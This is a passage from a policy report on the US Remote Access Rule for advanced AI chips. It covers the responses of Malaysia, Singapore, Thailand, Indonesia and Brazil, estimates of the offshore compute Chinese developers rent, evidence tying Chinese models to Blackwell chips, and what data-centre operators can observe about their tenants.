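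This is hard to fault as a statement of law. No treaty obliges Malaysia or Brazil to apply the EAR, and until November 2026 BIS itself advised that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR. In practice, however, the hosts cannot buy comparable chips elsewhere. Brazilian officials conceded in Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* that American control over production and supply gives Washington great influence over the chip trade.

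BIS gave the same reason for naming all five countries, a concern that buyers were diverting advanced computing equipment to China and other countries of concern. Outsiders have to infer the grounds specific to each country from events there. BIS had considered a step like this for more than a year. In July 2025, Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports* described a draft rule aimed only at Malaysia and Thailand.

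### Malaysia

Malaysia has the most to lose. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, in early November 2026 put the maximum power demand of its 117 data centres, including those still under construction, at about 23.5 gigawatts. Operating capacity is about 1.4 gigawatts, and industry insiders estimate that half of it serves the Chinese market. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year, 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion).

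The estimate of Chinese use cannot be checked because Malaysian regulations have not required data centres to name their end users. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that the largest cloud companies in Malaysia were mostly Western and used their capacity themselves. Both accounts can be true if Chinese tenants rent from smaller operators.

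To curb smuggling, Malaysia has since July 2025 required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, a measure it introduced under pressure from Washington. (One report in The Straits Times dates the requirement to July 2026, apparently by mistake.) No permit is needed to import the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Because the requirement applies only to chips leaving the country, it does not cover remote rental.

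The government's tone changed within days in November. On 10 November, Johari said there was no credible evidence on which to investigate the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. Two days later, he said he could not see what law he would use to investigate a company that bought chips for its own data centre (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). He announced the same day that the government was considering a law to make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of GPUs they brought in.

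After BIS released the rule, Johari told operators to follow it. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," he said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. In return, he asked Washington to vet the buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies intended to bring chips in. When BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in late November, the ministry directed operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of them. This went beyond what Malaysian law required, since Malaysia has no obligation to enforce the Entity List.

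The disclosure duty will cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Unless Parliament writes its own list of chips into the law, BIS will in effect decide which machines a Malaysian company must declare to the Malaysian government. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce its data centre bill in 2027. In late November the trade ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers, and Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Many operators will therefore have to answer BIS's questions about their customers by the February deadline, before a Malaysian law requires them to answer their own government's.

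Disruption to Malaysia's data centres would hurt the industry more than the wider economy. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that its worst case, a six-month disruption of data centres with a quarter of current construction postponed, would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

### Singapore

Singapore's exposure comes mainly from trade. About 22% of Nvidia's revenue was billed there in 2025, but only about 1% of the chips stayed in the country, because global companies centralise their invoices in Singapore and send the goods elsewhere. Someone diverting chips can use the same arrangement, which probably explains the listing better than Singapore's own data centres do.

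Singapore's government will not enforce American controls, but it can prosecute people who lie. In February 2025 police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud that month, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up. Because lying to the seller is an offence wherever the servers go, Singapore can punish some diversion while maintaining that it enforces only its own law. Renting servers to a Chinese company without deceiving anyone involves no such offence.

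Cases of this kind depend on evidence from the seller, which is often American. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, said the country had received very little information from the server maker Supermicro and had told its American counterparts so (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). She declined to speculate about why the US Justice Department and the FBI had not helped more. The Megaspeed investigation was still open in mid-November 2026, when Washington named Singapore as a diversion risk.

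Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded on 17 November by offering to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. He said the government tracks the chips used there and knows "exactly how they are deployed", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He cited BIS's on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025 as a precedent, though BIS blacklisted the company 17 months later.

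Singapore wants what its ministers call "trusted access", a dependable supply of chips for legitimate local companies. Teo raised this with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. The matter is urgent because of the exemption for American companies, which The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* expects to create a two-tier market.

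### Thailand

Thailand has more than 60 data centres and about 30 more under construction, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). Reports differ on the value of approved projects. The Thaiger reports that the Board of Investment approved three data-centre and hosting projects worth 913 billion baht in May 2026 alone, while The Nation's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows* (2026) gives 162 billion baht for eight projects approved that year. The larger figure may include hosting projects that the smaller one leaves out.

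Two American allegations probably led to the listing, the first of them about smuggling. The Bangkok company SiamAI denied in May 2026 that it had exported servers to China, according to The Standard's *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*. That month Thailand's Board of Investment and customs department announced that they would jointly monitor all imports and exports of electronics, and the board stopped giving incentives to companies that only import components, assemble them and ship them on.

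The second was the White House's accusation in July that Moonshot had trained its K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026), a Thai account, includes a denial from the Chinese embassy in Washington and a threat of sanctions from the US Treasury secretary, but no answer from the Thai government, which seems to have left the argument to the US and China. Thailand's measures against re-export would not have helped, because Moonshot was accused of using the chips inside the country.

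Days before the rule, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said that American curbs were unlikely to affect Thailand. He expected Chinese investors and American electronics suppliers to keep investing hundreds of billions of baht, according to 聯合新聞網's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國專家：資料中心投資恐延宕* (roughly, "US tightens AI chip exports; Thai expert fears data-centre delays"). By late November, his vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, had warned that new projects without American approval might not be able to finish construction. Nvidia had by then reportedly paused server shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Kirida promised to scrutinise data centres that import high-end chips and to act against any that re-export them.

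Concerns about electricity had changed Thai data-centre policy before US policy did. In July 2026 the National Energy Policy Council required large data-centre investors to post a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht for each megawatt they reserve, or 450 million baht (about $13.5 million) for a 100-megawatt site, to stop companies from hoarding grid capacity and reselling it. Investors recover half when their use reaches 50% of the proposed capacity and the rest at 70%. The council also approved in principle a separate tariff for data centres, so that households would not pay for the new power stations and lines. The initial proposal was five to six baht per kilowatt-hour, against a general rate of 3.95. Large projects must also submit water-management plans, and officials slowed approvals while they wrote the new criteria.

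In early November the Thai cabinet sorted data centres into seven classes by power use and planned to put those above 20 megawatts in industrial zones. Supparat Singhara na Ayutthaya, vice-chair of the Thai data-centre association, said in 聯合新聞網's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局 泰國資料中心協會：台灣具優勢* (roughly, "US chip controls affect AI plans; Thai data-centre association sees advantages for Taiwan") that it was lucky the government had only just begun to allocate power. If it had started six months earlier, he said, operators would already have signed Chinese customers, but now they can still change their customer mix. He speaks for the industry, but the point is plausible for projects that had no power allocation.

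### Indonesia

Indonesia's industry is younger. *Chip diplomacy* (2026), a Jakarta Post editorial, reports that the investment category made up largely of data centres brought in 195.7 trillion rupiah ($10.7 billion) between January and September 2026, 12.7% of all investment. It argues that Washington risks turning a country with little control over the chip race into "collateral damage". BIS could point to INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, and Indonesian police confirmed that the FBI had asked them to look into suspected smuggling involving Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026).

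On 27 November Meutya announced three steps. The ministries would agree on a common position, the government would strengthen enforcement and ask data centres to identify their customers, and it would open talks with Washington on licensing. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026), from the newspaper Jawa Pos, describes the second step as "know your customer" plus "know your customer's workload", so operators should also understand what their customers run. This goes further than Malaysia's planned disclosure of chips and electricity. So far it is only a request, and operators that rent out whole machines would find it hard to meet.

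Lenders have responded faster than the ministries. Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud company that INF's host, Indosat, is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September. The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Zankore has not drawn any of the money and that its banks are now asking whether the chips can lawfully reach Indonesia and serve remote users once there.

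### Brazil

Brazil stands out among the listed countries because so little diversion has been reported there. Most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia, according to Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Chinese-owned capacity is planned in Brazil, though, as TikTok announced a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará in December 2025. In Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, the Brazilian economist Igor Lucena attributes the listing to American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and with President Lula's criticism of Washington. Nothing in BIS's stated reasons supports him, but the lack of reported diversion does raise the question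 of whether the US had another motive.

Brazilian officials said on 17 November that they had not ruled out negotiating or contesting the measure, but that it had caused no significant concern within the executive. Two days later, Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reported that the government had set up a task force to assess its impact. The software industry association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, objected that the exemption for American-owned companies could create unequal competition. In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Antonelli (2026) accepts the security rationale but argues that the rule makes Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power's permission.

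### What Washington threatens

BIS says in the rule's preamble that the Commerce Department "will be actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" and lists the possible consequences for those countries.

- Import restrictions would reach well beyond data centres. AI-related exports helped Malaysia's economy grow 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so losing part of the American market could cost it far more than CIMB's worst case for the chip curbs. BIS cannot impose such restrictions with its licensing powers, and the administration would have to use trade law.
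- New licence requirements on advanced chips are within BIS's own power. It could impose on a tolerant state the requirement that the five countries already face, or tighten theirs.
- A lower status in the export-control system would take away licence exceptions for other controlled goods. The UAE's move into Country Group A:5 widened its access, and a downgrade would work in the opposite direction.
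- Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions apply to people and companies in the host state, as the seven Megaspeed listings did.

These threats make it risky for a host to say only that it has no duty to enforce American law. Much depends on what BIS means by "tolerate". It could mean ignoring evidence of evasion, or merely having no law that requires operators to name their tenants. Malaysia will have no such law until its planned disclosure law passes. The licence review also takes a country's cooperation into account, as Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) points out for Brazilian applicants. A government that wants chips for its own companies therefore has reason to build enforcement that Washington can see.

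### Competition among hosts

The four Southeast Asian governments are each talking to Washington separately. M. Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, said in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* that Indonesia should coordinate with its neighbours. But each government has a reason to negotiate alone. For example, if Singapore secures trusted access first, operators that need chips quickly will prefer Singapore to Johor.

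Rival countries outside the list gain less than they might expect, because operators in places such as Japan or South Korea avoid the five-country licence but still face the worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies. Lenders are already asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian AI cloud company, needs a licence for a South Korean site meant for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. According to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week the rule was released. Its plans for Europe face the same limit. Moving to another country would help a Malaysian or Thai operator with no large Chinese customers more than it would help Moonshot.

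Hosts could instead fill their sites with American tenants, whose chips are exempt from the five-country licence. On 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. If he imposes it, the tax will fall on these same tenants.

### What a host can guarantee

Foreign developers worry that a host may seize their equipment or read their data, so hosts also compete through legal promises. The oldest is investment protection, typically a treaty in which the host promises to compensate foreign investors for expropriation, treat them fairly, and let them bring claims before international arbitrators. China's 2009 investment agreement with the Southeast Asian states gives Chinese investors the right to arbitration. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American company there has to rely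 on arbitration clauses in its contracts or invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host.

Such treaties protect owners better than renters. A developer that builds its own data centre clearly has an investment, but one that leases chips for a year may have only a service contract, which arbitrators may not accept as an investment. An award also comes years later and pays for lost property, so it does little to help a developer whose training run was interrupted. And if BIS refuses a licence and the chips stop arriving, the host has not broken its promise.

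Protection against state access is harder to give, because an operator can promise not to look at a tenant's data, but only a statute or a treaty can limit the state's access. Saudi Arabia proposed such a statute in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment. Under the draft, a foreign government could run a data centre in the kingdom under its own law, or a company could run one under an agreement with that government. A third type of hub would let a commercial provider keep customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state. The consultation closed in May 2025 and the text still appears to be a draft, so for now a tenant in Riyadh can safely rely only on its contract and existing Saudi law.

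### The digital embassy

The model for these proposals is the digital embassy, servers in one country that stay, by agreement, under the law of another. Estonia has the best-known example. It runs most of its government online and fears that a cyberattack or an invasion could destroy its records. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg, and since 2019, according to EnterpriseAM, it has kept copies of core government databases in a data centre there.

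Estonia keeps copies of its registers on servers in Luxembourg so that it can restore them if it loses its data centres at home. The servers are in an ordinary secure data centre, since an embassy building would lack the power and cooling. Luxembourg provides the space, electricity and physical protection, while Estonia owns the data and controls the systems. Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, and a treaty protects the premises from search and seizure much as diplomatic law protects an embassy.

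Even this modest arrangement is demanding for the host. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that few countries would readily host sensitive work that they can't see. Luxembourg could agree because the contents are predictable, consisting of the land and population registers of a friendly EU state. Yasir Atalan of the CSIS Futures Lab thinks that other arrangements to move government data abroad will depend on reciprocity.

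The data embassy model suits a training cluster badly, partly because of the cluster's size. A copy of state registers fits in a few racks, and the originals are at home, so the host gains little by cutting it off. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would need more than 60 megawatts. Even if the host had promised never to enter, it could stop the training run by disconnecting the power, and the developer would have no second cluster to fall back on. The treaty would have to guarantee electricity as well as privacy, in a country where households may be competing for the same supply.

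Estonia's arrangement also differs in being between states, which are used to granting one another immunity. A developer is a company, so its home government would have to negotiate the treaty and answer for what the company did inside the facility. The host would be giving up its right to inspect a machine that can train models for cyberattacks or surveillance, while the US government threatens to punish it for tolerating evasion.

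The chips would also remain subject to American law despite any treaty between China and Malaysia. BIS treats a data centre that will not identify its customers as suspect. Keeping Malaysian officials out of a data centre would give a Chinese tenant the privacy it wants, but the operator would probably get no more chips for it. An American developer in Abu Dhabi is better placed, because the US government already wants to monitor the site and would benefit if the UAE promised to keep its officials out. Such a promise would make it unlawful for the UAE to copy a model's weights, but Emirati guards would still control physical access to the site.

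## How much frontier training depends on offshore compute

The US government, Chinese developers and host governments all act as though offshore compute were large enough to fight over. If Chinese developers do only a small part of their training abroad, the Remote Access Rule will barely slow them down, though Malaysian operators will lose them as tenants. If they do most of it abroad, the rule may be the most consequential chip control since 2022. Cloud companies know how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, writes that to her knowledge they don't disclose it to the public or the US government.

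### Counting rented chips

Analysts have tried to fill the gap by adding up chips. To compare different chips, they convert each into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that the H20 may still run finished models better than an H100 does. The unit therefore suits training better than inference.

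The most quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that IFP expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The Russian outlet ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (roughly, "China gets round US sanctions through the cloud") that IFP put remote access at 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Those shares are 22% and 32%, so "a quarter" slightly overstates the 2026 figure. The totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity.

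These accounts give IFP's central figures without ranges and do not explain how it estimated rentals, which are the hardest part to observe. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, does report a range for Huawei's 2026 production, which IFP expected to equal 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. If a B300 is counted as roughly equal to a B200, the top of that range is 400,000 H100-equivalents. By IFP's figures, Chinese firms were renting at least two and a half times as much compute as Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, would produce in all of 2026.

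King estimated upper and lower bounds on Chinese rentals. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million. Subtracting the chips that American frontier developers use left 11 million, and sorting the smaller buyers further left 9 million that anyone could rent. For the lower bound, she added up the Chinese rentals that journalists had reported, which came to 670,000. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

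In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million) and named remote access as one of the two largest uncertainties. A simulation that King cites put the rented part at about 1 million. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimated rented share from more than a third to about a fifth.

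| Estimate | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million | 2.8 million | Over a third |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | Not given | Nearly two-fifths at the low end (implied) |
| IFP for 2026, via ServerNews | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| IFP for the end of 2027, via ServerNews | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |
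| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | At least 1.2 million | At least 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |

King's share comes from her remark that rentals could be adding over 60% to the compute China already has. ChinaTalk's November total is its rented pool divided by one-fifth.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates for 2026 mostly agree that Chinese firms rent about a million H100-equivalents, probably in part because the analysts rely on the same press reports and Epoch AI data. The estimates differ much more on the compute inside China. ChinaTalk's implied total more than doubled between April and November, which reflects a new model as well as new chips.

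The Chinese government's count would push the rented share back up. The industry ministry's 2,185 exaflops at the end of June equal about 2.2 million H100s, if the ministry counts operations on 16-bit numbers. With 1.2 million rented chips added, that share is 35%. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a projection of 2,576.5 exaflops for the whole year from the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur. The ministry's count probably understates the total because it is unlikely to include many smuggled chips.

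King's upper bound also includes chips in the United States, which Chinese firms can rent remotely but which are not offshore compute. Epoch AI's customs-based data limit how much of the 9 million could be offshore. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% of King's 20 million is 3.6 million H100-equivalents, which European, Japanese and Gulf users also use. A million rented chips would be more than a quarter of that.

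Epoch AI's figures for China leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its import data count chips by location, while *AI Chip Owners* counts them by owner. A Blackwell that ByteDance rents in Johor, Malaysia, therefore counts as Malaysian in the first dataset and as the operator's in the second. The 10% excludes these rentals, so it does not measure China's share of usable compute.

The rental counts also leave out some offshore chips that Chinese companies own, having bought them through foreign subsidiaries before BIS's guidance of May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) reports that a source told the South China Morning Post the number of servers was probably in the hundreds of thousands. If that is even roughly right, offshore compute is considerably larger than the rented part. ByteDance and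 Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure of 19 November. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much compute as Chinese firms already rent.

A reported lease may also never become a working cluster. Oracle's five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent appeared to be one of the largest Chinese rentals anywhere, but Oracle cancelled it in early November after US officials expressed concern. Depending on the type of chip, the deal was equivalent to 8% to 20% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented pool.

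Forecasts differ even more. IFP expected rentals to almost triple in a year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected overseas leasing by the largest Chinese cloud companies to double by 2029, to nearly four gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the gap between the forecasts is smaller than it looks, but IFP's growth is still much faster. The Remote Access Rule has since made both forecasts out of date.

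### The share that can train a frontier model

Many of the chips in the total are too weak or too scattered for a frontier training run. ChinaTalk therefore made a second count of only clusters with more than 2,000 chips, well above the threshold of about 750 H100s at which the Remote Access Rule applies. Rented clusters made up about a third of the compute in this second count, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk describes its figures as illustrative.

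Data on individual sites support the size of the estimate. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at Epoch-tracked sites in Johor and Batam that probably have Chinese tenants. Three Johor sites hold 94% of the tracked overseas compute linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia's power figures lead to a similar estimate. Half of the country's operating data center capacity, about 700 megawatts, reportedly serves the Chinese market. That could power about 350,000 Blackwells, or 875,000 H100-equivalents, though this is an upper limit because some of the halls hold ordinary servers.

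A third of the suitable chips are offshore, but the share of frontier training done there may be different. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimated in April how much computing China's AI companies needed, instead of how many chips they had. It put the need for a dedicated training cluster at about 128,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the remaining need was for inference and reserves. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about chip utilization. If it is roughly right, the rented chips could handle all of China's frontier training several times over. The 36,000 Blackwells that ByteDance planned to rent from Aolani would alone have met 70% of that training need. China could therefore rent a fifth of its compute abroad and do nearly all its frontier training there, or very little.

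We don't know what tenants do with the chips. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Some of that capacity may be used to recommend videos rather than to train models. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal story carried in the Hindustan Times, gives a clearer indication. It reports that China's best developers still depend on Nvidia chips, especially for the intensive early stage of training, and that many gained access to them through data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. Industry insiders it cites say that the large clusters of smuggled chips inside China fall far short of what training needs.

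ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would add a little more than a month's delay to China's frontier compute by the end of 2028. Stopping about half would add roughly six months, the figure in the article's title. These are delays in compute, and the delay in model quality can be much smaller. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute, yet that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Removing all the rented compute would raise the compute ratio to about 20, but it is unclear how much further behind Chinese developers would fall as a result.

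### Billing addresses and customs records

Revenue and trade figures don't show who uses a chip. Caijing treats the rise in Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue, from 15% in late 2023 to about 22%, as confirmation of Southeast Asian demand for compute. But servers billed to Singapore can go straight to Texas or Frankfurt, so the increase can't confirm that demand.

Customs records are better because they track the goods, but exporting and importing countries report different figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, though some of it may come from differences in how countries record trade. If the servers did go to China, a count based on deliveries to Malaysia overstates the chips available for rent there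 and understates those in China. Even perfect customs data would not show whether a Malaysian bank or ByteDance uses a given server.

### Evidence from particular models

Three public claims connect named Chinese models to chips that their developers could not import.

The White House's claim that Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand to train Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, comes from a post on X by Kratsios. Caijing's account of the post gives no operator, number of chips or source. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot told Chinese media K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation. That reply doesn't address the claim about chips in Thailand. The Chinese embassy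 issued only a general denial.

Epoch's data do not confirm the Thai cluster, since nearly all the overseas capacity it links to Chinese tenants is in Johor and Batam, though a cluster of a few thousand chips could easily be too small for Epoch to track. Moonshot's plans to rent Blackwells in Indonesia and Europe are stronger evidence, although the European chips were for inference. Lin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that without overseas compute the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. If compute sets that pace, more than half of Moonshot's compute is overseas. The source may have had reasons to exaggerate, but the remark comes closer than any other public statement to quantifying one developer's dependence.

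The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which develops Doubao, were training in Southeast Asia. The accounts of its story give no number of chips and no reply from either company. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) repeats the claim and adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Such long contracts suggest that the customers expected to keep using the capacity, but a company might sign one for inference as well as for training. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, whom Lin quotes, says Alibaba and Moonshot rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres.

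**DePue's six models.** In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, citing traces of the chips in six models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) also reports this. Such traces are possible because hardware influences how developers store and round numbers. Blackwell, for example, has circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic that the previous generation lacks, so training a model in that format suggests that its developer had Blackwell chips. Business Standard's account includes no response from the four companies.

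Of the three findings, outsiders can check only DePue's, because anyone can download the weights. It covers only models with public weights, which excludes Doubao, and it identifies the type of chip but not its location. A developer could have used Blackwells in Thailand, smuggled ones in Shanghai, or ones that a foreign subsidiary bought. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 GB300s, the chip Kratsios said was in Thailand, turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the rack, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. If Blackwells were smuggled to DeepSeek, as reported, that would explain the trace in its models even if it rented no chips.

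Offshore training is the most likely explanation in Moonshot's case, where the traces and the White House claim overlap. For Alibaba and ByteDance, the evidence is the Financial Times' two sources and the companies' large leases. For DeepSeek, offshore training is no better supported than smuggling. The House Select Committee on the CCP goes much further, writing in a report that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western supply. But the committee lists third-country cloud access together with imported chipmaking equipment, imported memory and stolen model capabilities, so its claim is not evidence of what losing cloud access alone would do.

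### American developers

No American developer publishes what share of its compute is abroad. Most don't own the chips they use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These suppliers have chips in many countries and rent them to many customers.

Epoch's location data give a rough upper limit on the share of American companies' compute that is offshore. If these companies used all the compute in the United States and everywhere else outside China, the offshore part would be 18 of 90 percentage points, or a fifth. The real share must be lower, because Chinese tenants, European companies and Gulf governments use some of the offshore chips. The offshore share of training is probably lower still, since American cloud companies build abroad largely to be near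 users and comply with local data laws.

The Gulf's share is small so far. In November 2025, Washington approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. Together these equal about 175,000 H100s, less than 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of that year. SemiAnalysis expects American data centres of all kinds to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts equal 0.4% of that, and the full five-gigawatt campus would equal 9%, not counting any further American construction. A single developer could still depend heavily on one large offshore site. If OpenAI put its largest training run in Abu Dhabi, most of its frontier training would be offshore for several months, while the offshore share of all American compute stayed in single digits.

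### What would settle the question

Chinese firms rent enough compute abroad that losing it would hurt them, and would probably disrupt Moonshot's releases. The evidence does not show what fraction of Chinese frontier training happens offshore. Calculating it would require each developer's training chip-hours by country, and even accurate chip counts are not a substitute.

BIS may soon be able to measure part of this dependence from licence applications. Operators that already serve large Chinese tenants need a licence by 17 February 2027 and will have to describe those tenants when they apply. BIS expects only about a hundred additional applications a year under the new rule, so it could ask each operator how many chip-hours the customer uses and whether the customer trains models or serves them. It could then publish the total without naming anyone. Operators that drop their Chinese customers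 will not apply, so the figures would miss some of the rentals that the rule ended.

Outsiders can infer how much Chinese developers depend on offshore compute from what happens as access shrinks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare data-centre capacity in the region, which suggests that Chinese tenants were a large part of the business. Reuters reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was late, and one source said the rule could push it into 2027. But American developers were also blocking distillation that autumn, which can delay a model too. DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, which it is reportedly training on Huawei chips, will be a better test. If V5 keeps pace with American models, Chinese developers needed offshore Nvidia chips less than either side assumed.

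## Whether remote use can be detected and limited

The Remote Access Rule will slow Chinese developers only if operators can tell who is using their chips. Supporters think operators can, because renting several hundred AI chips is a large and well-documented transaction. Critics expect determined customers to hide behind other companies while honest operators pay for the checks.

### What an operator can see

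Ordinary business records contain most of what the rule requires. An operator has a contract with a named company, receives payments from a bank account, and can look up the company's directors and shareholders. Tenants near the threshold also spend too much to be overlooked. At $3 per chip-hour, roughly what Datasection appears to charge, the 334 B200s that make up 12 million TPP cost nearly $9 million a year. Any operator that checks its customers' credit should question a newly registered company that has no product and spends that much.

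The operator also knows how many chips each customer has and for how long, because it bills for them. If it knows which customers are Chinese, it can work out from its invoices whether they are over the threshold.

An operator can get some idea of what a tenant is running from power meters and network equipment, without reading any code. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. Traffic between the machines is heavy, but little leaves the building until the tenant copies the weights out. A model that serves the public receives requests from the internet all day, usually fewer at night. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart. Logins from Chinese network addresses are a clue to who is using the chips, but their absence proves little, since many companies route their staff's connections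 through offices in other countries.

Resale makes the actual user much harder to identify. If a Singaporean cloud company rents 2,000 chips and sublets them, the operator's contract, payment records and ownership checks all describe the Singaporean company. The operator can require a list of the reseller's customers but cannot independently verify it.

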